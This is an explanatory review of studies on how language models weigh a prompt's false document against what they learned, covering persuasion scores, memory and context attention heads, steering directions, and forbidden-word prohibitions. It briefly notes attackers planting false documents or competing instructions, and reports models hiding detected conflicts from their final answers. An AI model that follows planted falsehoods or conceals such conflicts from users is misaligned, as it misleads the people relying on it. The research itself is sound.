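Models followed the document less often when the fact was better known. Jeripity Venkata measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page and fitted a logistic regression, which treats the log-odds of following the document as a straight-line function of the logarithm of those views. In the test that followed the model's own answer, each increase in views by a factor of about 2.7 lowered the log-odds by 0.38 to 0.50, depending on the model, which cut the odds by 31% to 40%. Moving from a page with 100 views a month to one with 100,000 would therefore add 2.6 to 3.5 logits in favour of the learned answer. Claude followed the false sentence on 95.3% of the most obscure third of questions and 71.7% of the best-known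 third.

When the prompt contained no earlier answer, a question's popularity made almost no difference except in Llama. Popularity mattered again when the prompt included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge. Llama then followed the document on 55.9% of obscure questions and 27.3% of well-known ones.

### How far to trust these numbers

The biggest weakness is that the models often hadn't learned the answer. Without a document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. If a model never learned who directed an obscure film, there is little for a false name to contradict, so many of these prompts hardly involve a conflict. The effect of popularity may also come partly from whether the model had learned the fact, since the regression didn't control for this. But missing knowledge can't explain everything, because even in the best-known third, Claude followed a lone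 false sentence 98.7% of the time.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, avoided this problem by keeping only the 86 exam-style questions in health, economics and psychology that each of their five models had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then showed the models an encyclopedia-style passage supporting a plausible wrong option. The models still usually chose the passage's answer, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others.

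The effect of committing to an answer is less certain. In another version of the test, a single message contained the model's previous answer followed by the false sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.2% of the time in this version, compared with 84.0% when its answer appeared as an earlier reply. The two versions differed in wording as well as in the structure of the conversation, although Jeripity Venkata concludes that only the structure had changed. Only the version with the earlier reply included a statement that a new source disagreed, which is a cue that something may be wrong.

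Some of the false answers were also absurd. One named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008, decades after he died. Prompts like these can make a model seem to favor what it learned when it may only be rejecting implausible answers. Jeripity Venkata found the problem while examining the 60 questions on which Llama had not followed a lone false sentence. Leaving out all 60 roughly halved the effect of popularity on Llama in the later test.

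The questions were mostly about films, books and other creative works, and every false document was a single sentence. The study therefore never compared coherent with incoherent documents. The framework treats coherence as the main factor when a document appears alone, but that part relies on the earlier experiments. The paper's discussion of safety also misstates how often GPT-5.5 followed the document after giving its own answer. It lists 94.6% for well-known facts, but the paper's results show 71.0% for those facts and 94.6% for obscure ones.

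### Scoring a document's influence

A context-following rate records only which answer won. It misses a document that moves a model from 99% confidence in its answer to 55%. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that use all the probabilities. The persuasion score belongs to a context, meaning any text placed before the question, and it measures how far that text shifts the model's answers. The susceptibility score belongs to an entity, such as a country, and it is the average persuasion over many possible contexts:

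- persuasion of context *c* = Σ over answers *a* of p(a | c, question) × ln[p(a | c, question) ÷ p(a | question)]
- susceptibility of the entity = Σ over contexts *c* of p(c) × persuasion of *c*

Here p(a | question) is the probability of an answer averaged over all the contexts, and p(c) is the weight of each context. Both scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A persuasion score of 0 means that the answer probabilities given the context equal their averages over all the contexts.

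In this example with made-up probabilities, a model is asked for Austria's official language and can answer only German or Tagalog. The prompt includes one of ten equally likely contexts. Nine are irrelevant, and with any of them the model gives German a probability of 98%. The tenth states that the official language is Tagalog.

| Context | German | Tagalog | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tagalog claim | 20% | 80% | 1.38 |
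| Each irrelevant sentence | 98% | 2% | 0.05 |
| Average of all ten | 90.2% | 9.8% | – |

The first score is 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.902) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.098), or 1.38. Austria's susceptibility is the average of the ten scores, 0.1 × 1.38 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.18. If the model had learned the fact more firmly, so that the claim raised Tagalog's probability to only 10%, the claim's persuasion would be 0.06 and Austria's susceptibility would be 0.007.

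Du and colleagues computed the scores for 122 types of fact, using 600 contexts for each type. They tested six models from Pythia, a family of open base models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Contexts that named the entity in the question were almost always more persuasive than those that didn't. Adding "Definitely" to a claim made it more persuasive on yes-or-no questions but not generally on open ones.

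They also compared real entities with invented ones, expecting the real ones to be less susceptible. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the real entities were clearly less susceptible for 73 of the 122 types of open question, and official languages were among the strongest cases. For the other types, the model may not have known much about the real entities either. Susceptibility fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The scores were based only on the first token of each answer, which adds noise when two answers begin the same way.

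Persuasion scores have no direction. A sentence that makes the model more certain of German scores above zero, just like one that moves it towards Tagalog. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, fix this with a targeted persuasion score, for which the researcher first chooses a target:

- targeted persuasion = distance to the target without the context − distance to the target with it

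The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability between answers, counting both amount and distance, that turns one distribution into the other. In the simplest version, every wrong answer is equally far from the target, and the score is just the change in the target's probability. If the model gives Tagalog 2% with no context and 80% after the false claim, the claim scores +0.78 towards Tagalog and −0.78 towards German. The researcher can also set some wrong answers closer to the target than others. For a film rating with a target of five stars, moving the model from two stars to four would then count as progress.

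Nguyen and colleagues tested the simple version on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with 500 false claims about official languages. Some claims raised the false answer's probability a lot without making it the top choice, an effect that a context-following rate would have missed. But a strong cue still scores close to zero if the learned answer starts out much more probable than the false one, because the score measures changes in probability, not log-odds.

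### What else changes the outcome

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and varied the task. Their passages agreed with what the model had learned, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If the model had learned that an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction might be that Mars's gravity caused them, and the absurd one that a dance party did.

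When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly, and only 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. These passages were longer and more detailed than Jeripity Venkata's single sentences, which may be why GPT-5.2 struggled and GPT-5.5 rarely did.

The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, wasn't completely reliable either. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was absurd than when it agreed with what the model had learned. Scores dropped very little on tasks that only required copying a sentence from the passage.

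*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models generally kept the learned answer more often, but small models often had not learned the fact in the first place. The Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, for example, could not name any of the authors in a set of questions about books. The result looks like the reverse of the flipped-label experiments, in which larger models followed the prompt more readily. With facts, size seems to strengthen the learned answer more than the influence of the prompt.

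In 17 of the 31 models, resistance to the document was higher for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. The pattern disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much text may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well, though the word counts used in the study may also poorly reflect the training data.

The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the learned answer to a plain question. When the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", the model gave the learned answer 95% of the time. "Of course" presumably cues common knowledge, here the learned answer. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text without the markers of a chat, so the chat models might respond differently in normal use. Even so, a model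 clearly doesn't follow documents at one fixed rate.

Adding text that supported the false answer usually made that answer more probable. Expanding the claim into a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the false answer's probability in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. Repeating the false sentence once was enough to make every Pythia model follow the context 85% to 97% of the time.

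Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a passage helped models on tasks that required them to use it, sometimes more than adding an explanation of why the passage was right. Repetition interfered less when the models were supposed to use their own knowledge.

Irrelevant text had less predictable effects. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. With the same filler, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral base model followed the statement less often, by 39 percentage points.

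### When should the document win?

A model should follow the document when the user asks what the document says, as in a summary, or asks it to accept a premise for a story. It should also usually follow a document that is reliable and newer than its training data. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina were the champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before then needs the prompt to correct it. Resisting a document because it contradicts a well-known fact is unhelpful here, since who the world champions are is very well known but changes every few years.

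A model should also rely on the supplied text when it grades other models' answers. It should compare them with a reference answer, whatever it has learned about the subject. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes failed to do this. For example, it marked down a reply that repeated a passage's terrible advice on toothache, which included motor oil, even though the reply matched the reference answer on that point.

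A model should follow what it learned when someone asks for the truth and the document is false, whether by mistake or because an attacker planted it. But a correct update and a convincing lie can look identical in the prompt. If the model can't tell which it has been given, it should report the disagreement. Luo and colleagues found that models did so in only about a third of their multiple-choice answers. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning than in the answer the user would read.

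Responses that mentioned the conflict were also much more likely to keep the correct answer. But a model may detect conflicts more often on subjects it learned well, so this doesn't establish that asking it to look for conflicts would make it more accurate.

In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a faulty document, GPT-5.4 tended to do the work and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse when the stakes were high. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models in the system prompt to check unverified claims against their own knowledge. Instructions have a large effect, so this could plausibly work, but nobody in these studies tested it against an attacker, who could put competing instructions in the document.

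## Where in the network is the choice between memory and prompt made?

The model chooses between memory and prompt mostly in the second half of the network, where attention heads bring both candidate answers to the last position and one ends up with the higher logit. There may also be an earlier signal in the middle layers that determines which answer those heads bring.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied the choice with prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A model that follows the prompt continues with "basketball", and one that follows what it learned in training continues with "soccer" or "football".

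### One conflict, layer by layer

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced this kind of conflict through GPT-2 XL, a base model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads, and found similar trends in GPT-J. Their prompts gave a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. Applied to the Messi prompt, the steps would be:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward networks add information at each position, so the stream at "Messi" comes to include facts about him.
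2. In the early to middle layers, attention heads carry the question to the last position. What is being asked ("plays the sport of") arrives first, followed by whom it is about.
3. In the middle to late layers, heads at the last position collect the answers. They get "soccer" mainly from Messi's name in the first sentence, and "basketball" from the word itself.

Jin and colleagues tested the last step by blocking attention from the last position to particular words. On prompts where GPT-2 XL gave the learned answer, that answer became more probable when they blocked attention to the false answer, and less probable when they blocked attention to the country's name in the false sentence.

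They also tried prompts with two sentences, one giving the true capital and one a false capital. GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, and it copied the answer from the first sentence instead of retrieving it from the country's name. This may help explain why newer models become more resistant to a document once their own answer is in the conversation, since they can then copy that answer too.

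Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to look for where their 31 models make the choice. The lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if the network ended there. In every model family, the two answers' probabilities separated decisively only in the second half of the network. But the lens detects a preference only once it shows up in the answers' logits, so an earlier layer could make the choice in a form the lens doesn't detect.

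### How to score a head

Because the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can work out what each head adds to the final logits. They multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix's rows for the two answers, then subtract one result from the other:

- head's score = logit it adds to "basketball" − logit it adds to "soccer"

These are made-up values for three heads:

| Head | Adds to "basketball" | Adds to "soccer" | Score | Role index |
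|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.3 | +1.2 | +0.67 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.69 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.06 |

Head A is a context head, which favours the prompt's answer, and head B is a memory head, which favours the learned answer. Head C has a score near zero even though it contributes a lot to both answers. To find heads like C, Pandere and colleagues divide the score by the total size of the two contributions, which gives an index from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head.

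The score leaves out a head's indirect effects on the answer, which come from altering what later heads do. Pandere and colleagues therefore chose the most important heads by how much a slight change in each head's output would change the final difference between the two logits. This measure includes the effects on later layers, but it is an approximation that may fail for large changes.

Researchers can test the heads with the highest scores directly by ablating them. They can also use path patching, which starts with two runs on prompts that differ in one word, such as "basketball" and "soccer". They copy a head's output from one run into the other, but let the change reach the logits only along a chosen route, holding the other heads at their original outputs. This separates the head's own effect from the changes it would cause in other heads.

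### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, found that changing a single attention head could reverse most of a model's answers. They gave Pythia-1.4B nearly 63,000 prompts with false capitals, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and scored its 384 heads on a sample of these prompts. One head in layer 15 consistently favoured the learned capital. Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86% and cut the share of learned answers from 43% to 4%.

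A negative multiplier makes the head suppress the learned capital rather than just switching the head off, so the result doesn't show that the model normally resolves the conflict by turning this head up or down.

The head was also more specialized than its name suggests. Its weights mostly promoted geographical words. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on prompts about other subjects, such as which company made the Apple A5 chip, the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones.

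Jin and colleagues had broader success by removing several heads at once. In eight models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, they used path patching to find memory heads, which promote the learned answer, and context heads, which promote the answer in the prompt. On the capitals task, removing context heads raised the average share of learned answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

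*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) described the conflict in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B as a competition between recalling a fact and copying from the prompt. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) summarises and retests its claims. The few attention heads that determined the outcome all attended to the false answer in the prompt, whichever answer they made more likely. Those that made the learned answer more likely did so mainly by suppressing the false one, so they may not retrieve any facts.

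In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that these heads don't distinguish false statements from true ones either. They replaced the false statement in each prompt with a true one and multiplied the heads' attention to the answer by ten. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, this should not have reduced accuracy. But both models gave the right answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B often wrote "the" or "also" instead.

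Much of what looked like recall in GPT-2 was also copying, because the subject's name contained the answer in 62% of its prompts, as in "Apple A5". When the same heads were strengthened tenfold and the prompt included a false statement, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time if the name contained it and 23% of the time if it did not.

Campregher and colleagues also found heads whose role depended on the subject matter. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the false answer in questions about locations and the true answer in questions about languages. Its average score over all the prompts was close to zero, so researchers who check only averages would miss it.

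### Heads that do both jobs

An attention head's role can change even when the fact stays the same. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared a short false statement about a capital with a coherent passage making the same claim. (This is a different Li from the one who ran the coin-toss experiments.) Most of the analysis used a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters.

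They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer after a terse statement, by 11 to 18 percentage points. After a coherent passage, removing two of the four still increased it, but removing either of the other two lowered it by 13 or 17 points. (The paper calls all four context heads, although a head that holds back the prompt's answer would usually count as a memory head.)

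Li and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream. A head's behavior depends on the stream it receives, and a coherent passage changes that stream. Heads are easy to score because their contributions add together, but the sum is misleading in one respect because those contributions aren't independent.

The same problem appears when researchers remove several heads together. With a coherent false passage in the prompt, the probability of the learned answer started at 3%. Removing the most useful head raised it to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%. Removing the top ten raised it to only 14%, even though removing each of the ten alone had helped.

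Li and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model twice. They first saved the outputs of about five reliable heads from an unaltered run, where changes to earlier heads couldn't distort them. During the second run, they added scaled copies of those outputs. This almost completely reversed the models' preference for the prompt's answer, even after a coherent passage.

### Instruction tuning mostly keeps the same heads

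Pandere and colleagues asked whether instruction tuning creates new heads for handling conflicts or adjusts the ones the base model already has. They compared base and instruct versions of three small open models, using 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. The table shows context-following rates for terse and coherent claims, and the effect of ablating each model's five most important context heads.

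| Model | Terse statement | Coherent passage | Fall on terse statements after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 67.5% | 98.3% | 31 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 26.3% | 95.4% | 10 points |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, base | 64.5% | 100% | 41 points |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, instruct | 22.0% | 87.8% | 12 points |
| Gemma-3-4B, base | 87.0% | 99.7% | 83 points |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruct | 36.9% | 99.2% | 34 points |

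The instruct models rejected most of the terse statements but accepted nearly all the coherent passages. In the Messi example, the coherent version adds that he is a professional basketball player who was drafted into the NBA. Instruction tuning therefore gave these models little protection against a well-written falsehood, and it could also make them reject a true update stated in one bare sentence.

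In each model family, eight or nine of the ten most important heads on terse prompts were the same before and after tuning, and only two or three heads switched between promoting the memorized answer and promoting the answer in the prompt. Most of the shared heads were in the upper half of the network. The connections between components changed more. The overlap between the fifty most important connections before and after tuning was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen, where 1 means the sets were identical.

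The ablation results are the best evidence that these heads matter. Removing five random heads from the same layers changed the context-following rate by 3 points or less on average. In the base models, removing memory heads raised the rate by 8 to 20 points, a smaller effect than removing context heads.

The instruct models started from lower rates and had much smaller absolute falls. As a proportion of the starting rate, the fall was 46% before tuning and 38% after it for Llama, 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 95% and 92% for Gemma. These similar proportions support the claim that the same heads have much the same function in both versions.

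The study doesn't explain well why context-following fell so far. Pandere and colleagues attribute the fall to a slight reweighting of the heads towards memory. But the average role index moved towards memory by only 0.009 in Llama and 0.046 in Gemma, and in Qwen it moved 0.003 towards the prompt, while the context-following rates fell by 41 to 50 points. Small changes in many heads could add up, or tuning could have changed something outside these heads.

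The prompts with terse and coherent claims also differed in ways other than coherence. The coherent prompts repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with a question and the start of an answer, whereas the terse ones ended with an unfinished sentence. Repetition and the form of the question can both have large effects, so coherence may not explain all of the difference in results.

### Why 22% in one study and 98% in another?

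In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed a single false sentence about 98% of the time, compared with 22% to 37% for the instruct models that Pandere and colleagues tested. The form of the prompt could explain much of this gap. Jeripity Venkata asked ordinary questions in a chat, while Pandere and colleagues gave even the instruct models a sentence to complete as raw text, without chat markers.

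Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B never gave the learned capital in reply to a plain question, but gave it 71% of the time when the false statement was followed by "The capital of", the country's name and "is". The prompts in *Rewired or Gated?* take the second form.

The studies also tested different facts. The models didn't know the answers to many of Jeripity Venkata's questions. In *Rewired or Gated?*, about 70% of the prompts for Llama and Qwen concerned athletes and their sports, and a model that knows only a little about an athlete may still know the sport.

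The models also differ in size and training. Those with 3 or 4 billion parameters are far smaller than current commercial assistants, whose developers have good reason to train them to use search results and uploaded files.

Scoring probably explains little of the gap. Pandere and colleagues looked for either answer in the first ten tokens of a reply, so a later answer would have counted as neither. But in the Gemma instruct model only 48 of 870 replies contained neither answer, and comparing the two answers' probabilities directly gave rates within 2.6 points of the reported ones. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

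### What happens during instruction tuning

The effect of tuning varies between models. Fouilhé and colleagues, who also used terse false statements and raw text, found that post-training reduced how often the Qwen3 models gave the learned answer by an average of 12.7 points. The instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3 models gave it 20.9 points more often than the base versions, while the reasoning versions gave it 5 points less often.

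One reason may be that the effect changes direction during training. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models repeatedly during instruction tuning. When the prompt conflicted with memory, Llama2-7B's reliance on the prompt rose from 30% to 60% early on, then fell to about 35%. Scores on standard tests, including one of reading comprehension, kept improving long after the fall began. They found the same rise and fall in Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, and with all three instruction datasets they tried.

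The pattern also appears in tasks that don't involve facts. In one test, the model was instructed to write a phrase ending in "heavy", but the phrase began with "Absence makes the heart grow", which strongly cues "fonder". The model's success rate rose from 40% to 70%, then declined.

Goyal and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the training examples that include a passage into two groups. Some can't be answered without the passage, such as a question about the total price of the trip in an attached itinerary. Others include a passage that repeats what the model has already learned.

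Early in tuning, the model does worst on the first group. Training adjusts the weights most where the errors are largest, so the model learns to use the passage. Once it does this well, most of the remaining error comes from the second group, where the model can improve by relying on what it has memorised. This makes it rely less on the prompt everywhere, including in conflicts that the training data didn't cover.

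They proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer transformer and ruled out two simpler explanations in Llama2-7B. Removing training examples that mentioned countries or capitals didn't prevent the fall on questions about capitals, so the model wasn't just memorising more of the relevant facts. Keeping only the training examples that came with a passage didn't help either.

In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models became worse at using text supplied by the user when the prompt included chat markers. They emphasise the lack of training examples that require such text. An earlier version (2024) reports that few examples in three common datasets depend on the user's text, which could teach a model to give it less weight. Goyal and colleagues' second result suggests that adding more examples with passages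 won't be enough if the model already knows what the passages say.

The training data still matters. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models tuned on examples with supporting text relied more on the text they were given and less on memory. An instruct model's behaviour when memory and prompt conflict may therefore depend on the mix of examples and when its developers stopped training. But the explanation doesn't fully account for the results in *Rewired or Gated?*. The three instruct models there ended far below their base versions, while Llama2-7B ended slightly above its starting point.

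### A knob for following the prompt

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a signal that determines whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory. They wrote pairs of prompts that shared a false statement and a question, but one prompt told the model to use only the context and the other told it to ignore the context. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both answers right.

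They then copied the outputs of attention layers at the last position from one run into the other. Copying those from layers 12 to 16, out of 32, was enough to switch the answer. The answer from the prompt didn't become probable until after layer 24, so the middle layers seemed to carry the instruction about which source to use rather than the answer itself.

To isolate that signal, they searched for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the direction until swapping only that part of the stream between the two runs swapped the answers. If *u* is a vector of length 1 pointing in this direction, the amount of the signal in the stream is the dot product u·stream. The researchers can then replace it with any value *c*:

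- new stream = stream − (u·stream)u + cu

With no instruction in the prompt, setting *c* to 6 made the model favour the prompt's answer, and setting it to −6 made it favour the learned one. For example, given "The capital of France is London" and asked for the capital, the model should answer "London" at 6 and "Paris" at −6. The fine-tuned model got both answers right for 83% of the pairs this way, and for 95% with written instructions.

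The same direction worked in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without the fine-tuning. With it, the model got 73% of the pairs right, well above its score with written instructions. In the base model, the direction scored 0% on plain questions but worked very well when the prompt contained ten examples of the task.

The direction most likely transfers because the original model already has it and later layers already respond to it. Fine-tuning would then only teach the model to set the right value when it reads an instruction. In support of this, Minder and colleagues found that the versions of the model that did better on the task tended to be those in which the two instructions moved the signal further apart (a correlation of 0.91). The base model's failure on plain questions is compatible with this explanation, because the model may not answer questions without examples. Pandere and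 colleagues found that tuning keeps most of the same heads, which also makes the transfer less surprising.

Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B. The method was more reliable when the model could copy the answer than when it had to reason from the false statement, for example by using a changed value in a sum.

The evidence for a single direction is compatible with the evidence for many heads. Heads in the middle layers could set the signal along this direction, and heads in later layers could respond by copying from the prompt or recalling from memory. This would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that a head's role depends on the stream it receives. However, the studies used different models, and none showed that the direction controls the heads the others identified.

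The search also looked for only one direction. Its success shows that one is enough to change the answer, but the model may have others. The researchers found this direction using explicit instructions. When a prompt contains a false statement and no instruction, the usual answer could depend more on how strongly the later heads favour each answer than on this direction.

### Why copying is easier to induce than recall

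Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, also pushed models towards both recall and copying, and found that one was easier to induce than the other. They wrote thousands of sentences containing a false answer. Half addressed the question, for example by placing Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas. The other half were irrelevant to it, such as a sentence about the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. They subtracted the average activations for the relevant sentences from those for the irrelevant ones. The resulting vector should favour recall when added and copying when subtracted.

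Subtracting three times the vector made Gemma2-2B copy false answers that it would otherwise have ignored. This worked at the subject's name, at the false answer or at the last position, with little loss of fluency. Restoring recall required adding thirty times the vector, worked only at the false answer and reduced fluency. T5Gemma-2B behaved similarly, but the effects were weaker in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

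Farahani and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that copying only requires more attention to a word already in the prompt, while recall requires the model to stop attending to that word and then retrieve an answer that isn't in the prompt. When they added the vector at the false answer, attention to that answer fell in later layers and attention to the subject rose. They argue that by the last position the model has already selected the false answer, so blocking the copy there doesn't bring back the learned answer.

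"Easier" here refers to the strength and placement of the push, not its success rate. At the best layer on one set of questions, the stronger push restored the true answer 66% of the time in Gemma2-2B, while the weaker one produced copying only 34% of the time. The multipliers of 3 and 30 also aren't directly comparable, because each layer has its own vector and the two kinds of push worked best at different layers.

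The prompt may also have contributed to the asymmetry. It told the models to copy the exact answer from the context if it was there and to use their own knowledge only if it wasn't. Pushing the models towards recall therefore meant overcoming instructions that already favoured copying.

Yu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry without such an instruction, since strengthening their memory head raised the share of learned answers only from 43% to 50%. But Jin and colleagues could shift models about equally far in either direction by removing heads. Minder and colleagues' knob also restored learned answers from the last position, where Farahani and colleagues had found it was too late to do so. Minder and colleagues used larger models and searched for the direction that best switched the answers, instead of taking a difference between averages. Recall may therefore be possible to induce at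 that position, but harder to induce with a simple vector.

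## Why do models say a word they have been told not to say?

Models say a forbidden word mostly because it was already the likely answer and the instruction doesn't lower its probability enough. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France in one word and adds "do not use 'Paris'". Unlike a prompt with a document that contradicts the learned answer, this prompt contains only the learned answer, so copying and recall both favour "Paris", and only the words "do not use" count against it.

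Naming a word in a prompt can make the model more likely to say it, even when the prompt forbids it, much as people told not to think about a white bear tend to think about one. This is a popular explanation for why models say forbidden words, but the evidence that it causes most failures is weak.

### How likely was the word to begin with?

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested prohibitions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious single-word answer. The prompts included unfinished idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, everyday knowledge and some surreal sentences. Each prompt had two versions, which differed only in that one contained a sentence forbidding the obvious answer. Rana sampled 16 answers to each forbidding prompt at a temperature of 1, for a total of 40,000 answers.

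The study's main measure is semantic pressure, P0, which is the probability that the model's answer begins with the word when nothing forbids it:

- P0 = Σ over spellings of p(spelling) × p(the word ends there, given that spelling)

The spellings differ in capitalization and in whether they start with a space. The second factor excludes longer words, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris".

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
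|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a logistic curve to all 40,000 answers:

- probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76·P0)

At P0 = 0 this gives σ(−2.95), or a 5% chance that the model gives the forbidden word. At P0 = 1 it gives σ(−0.19), or 45%. The curve therefore predicts that a model that would otherwise have given the word every time will avoid it about 55% of the time when told to.

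The curve fits the averages in the table closely, with an R² of 0.93, but it predicts individual answers poorly. Its pseudo-R² is 0.165, where 0 means no better than predicting the same violation rate for every prompt and 1 means perfect prediction. Some of the remaining variation comes from random sampling, but prompts with the same pressure also had very different violation rates. P0 is therefore much more useful for estimating how often a large set of prohibitions will fail than for predicting whether a particular one will.

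### What differs when the instruction fails?

Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's greedy answer contained the forbidden word, and as a success otherwise. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. At high pressure (0.8 and above), the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and only 0.19 in failures.

Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure. If the instruction lowers a word's probability from 0.95 to 0.05, the word is very unlikely to remain the greedy answer, so failures rarely include drops that large. Sorting prompts by outcome would therefore produce a gap even if the instruction's effect varied at random.

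Averaging over both groups avoids the problem. Rana's figures imply that the instruction lowered the word's probability by about 0.56 on average at high pressure. The definition doesn't explain why the reduction was nearly total for about half the prompts and small for the rest.

At low pressure (below 0.2), the instruction had an average effect close to zero. It lowered the word's probability by 0.02 in the 942 successes and raised it by 0.41 in the 62 failures. Rana argues that this reversal isn't a product of the definition. But a word that starts below 0.2 usually has to become more probable before it can be the greedy answer, so sorting by outcome could explain much of the reversal.

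Rana then used the logit lens to follow the word through the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Its probability stayed near zero until layer 22. On high-pressure prompts without the instruction, it then rose to about the same level in both groups, 0.94 in failures and 0.93 in successes. With the instruction, it still reached 0.86 in failures, but in successes it peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22. (These figures count only the word's first token, which other words may share.)

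The feed-forward networks in layers 22 to 27 pushed towards the forbidden word in both groups, and attention in the last few layers pushed against it. These were their contributions to its logit at layer 27, on high-pressure prompts with the instruction:

| Outcome | Feed-forward network | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Failure | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Without the instruction, the contributions were almost identical in the two groups. The feed-forward difference is larger, at 2.7 logits against 0.4. This doesn't show that the prohibition acts mainly on the feed-forward networks, because they respond to a residual stream that attention heads have already changed. Rana also scored only the forbidden word, not its lead over a rival.

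To test causation, Rana replaced the residual stream at the last position in 250 prompts with the stream from the run without the instruction. Doing this at any layer up to 17 changed almost nothing. In successes, the replacement raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 before layer 26 and by 0.24 at layer 26. Rana also reports a rise of 0.38 at layer 27, but that is the last layer, so replacing the stream there reproduces the output of the run without the instruction.

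In failures, the replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15 at layer 24, so the instruction had made the word more likely by that point. This is some of the better evidence that naming a word can backfire, although the 250 prompts included a larger share of low-pressure failures than the full set.

### Does naming the word prime it?

If naming "Paris" primes the model to say it, the word's probability should be higher with the instruction than without. Rana found this in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. The first version of the study had no such comparison with successes. (Rana later reran all the experiments to correct this and several other errors.)

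The instruction was twice as likely to raise the word's probability in failures as in successes. But successes were three times as common, so the model still avoided the word in most cases where its probability rose (about 240 successes and 170 failures). The test also counts any rise, however small, and failures would show more rises anyway because they are defined by the word remaining probable.

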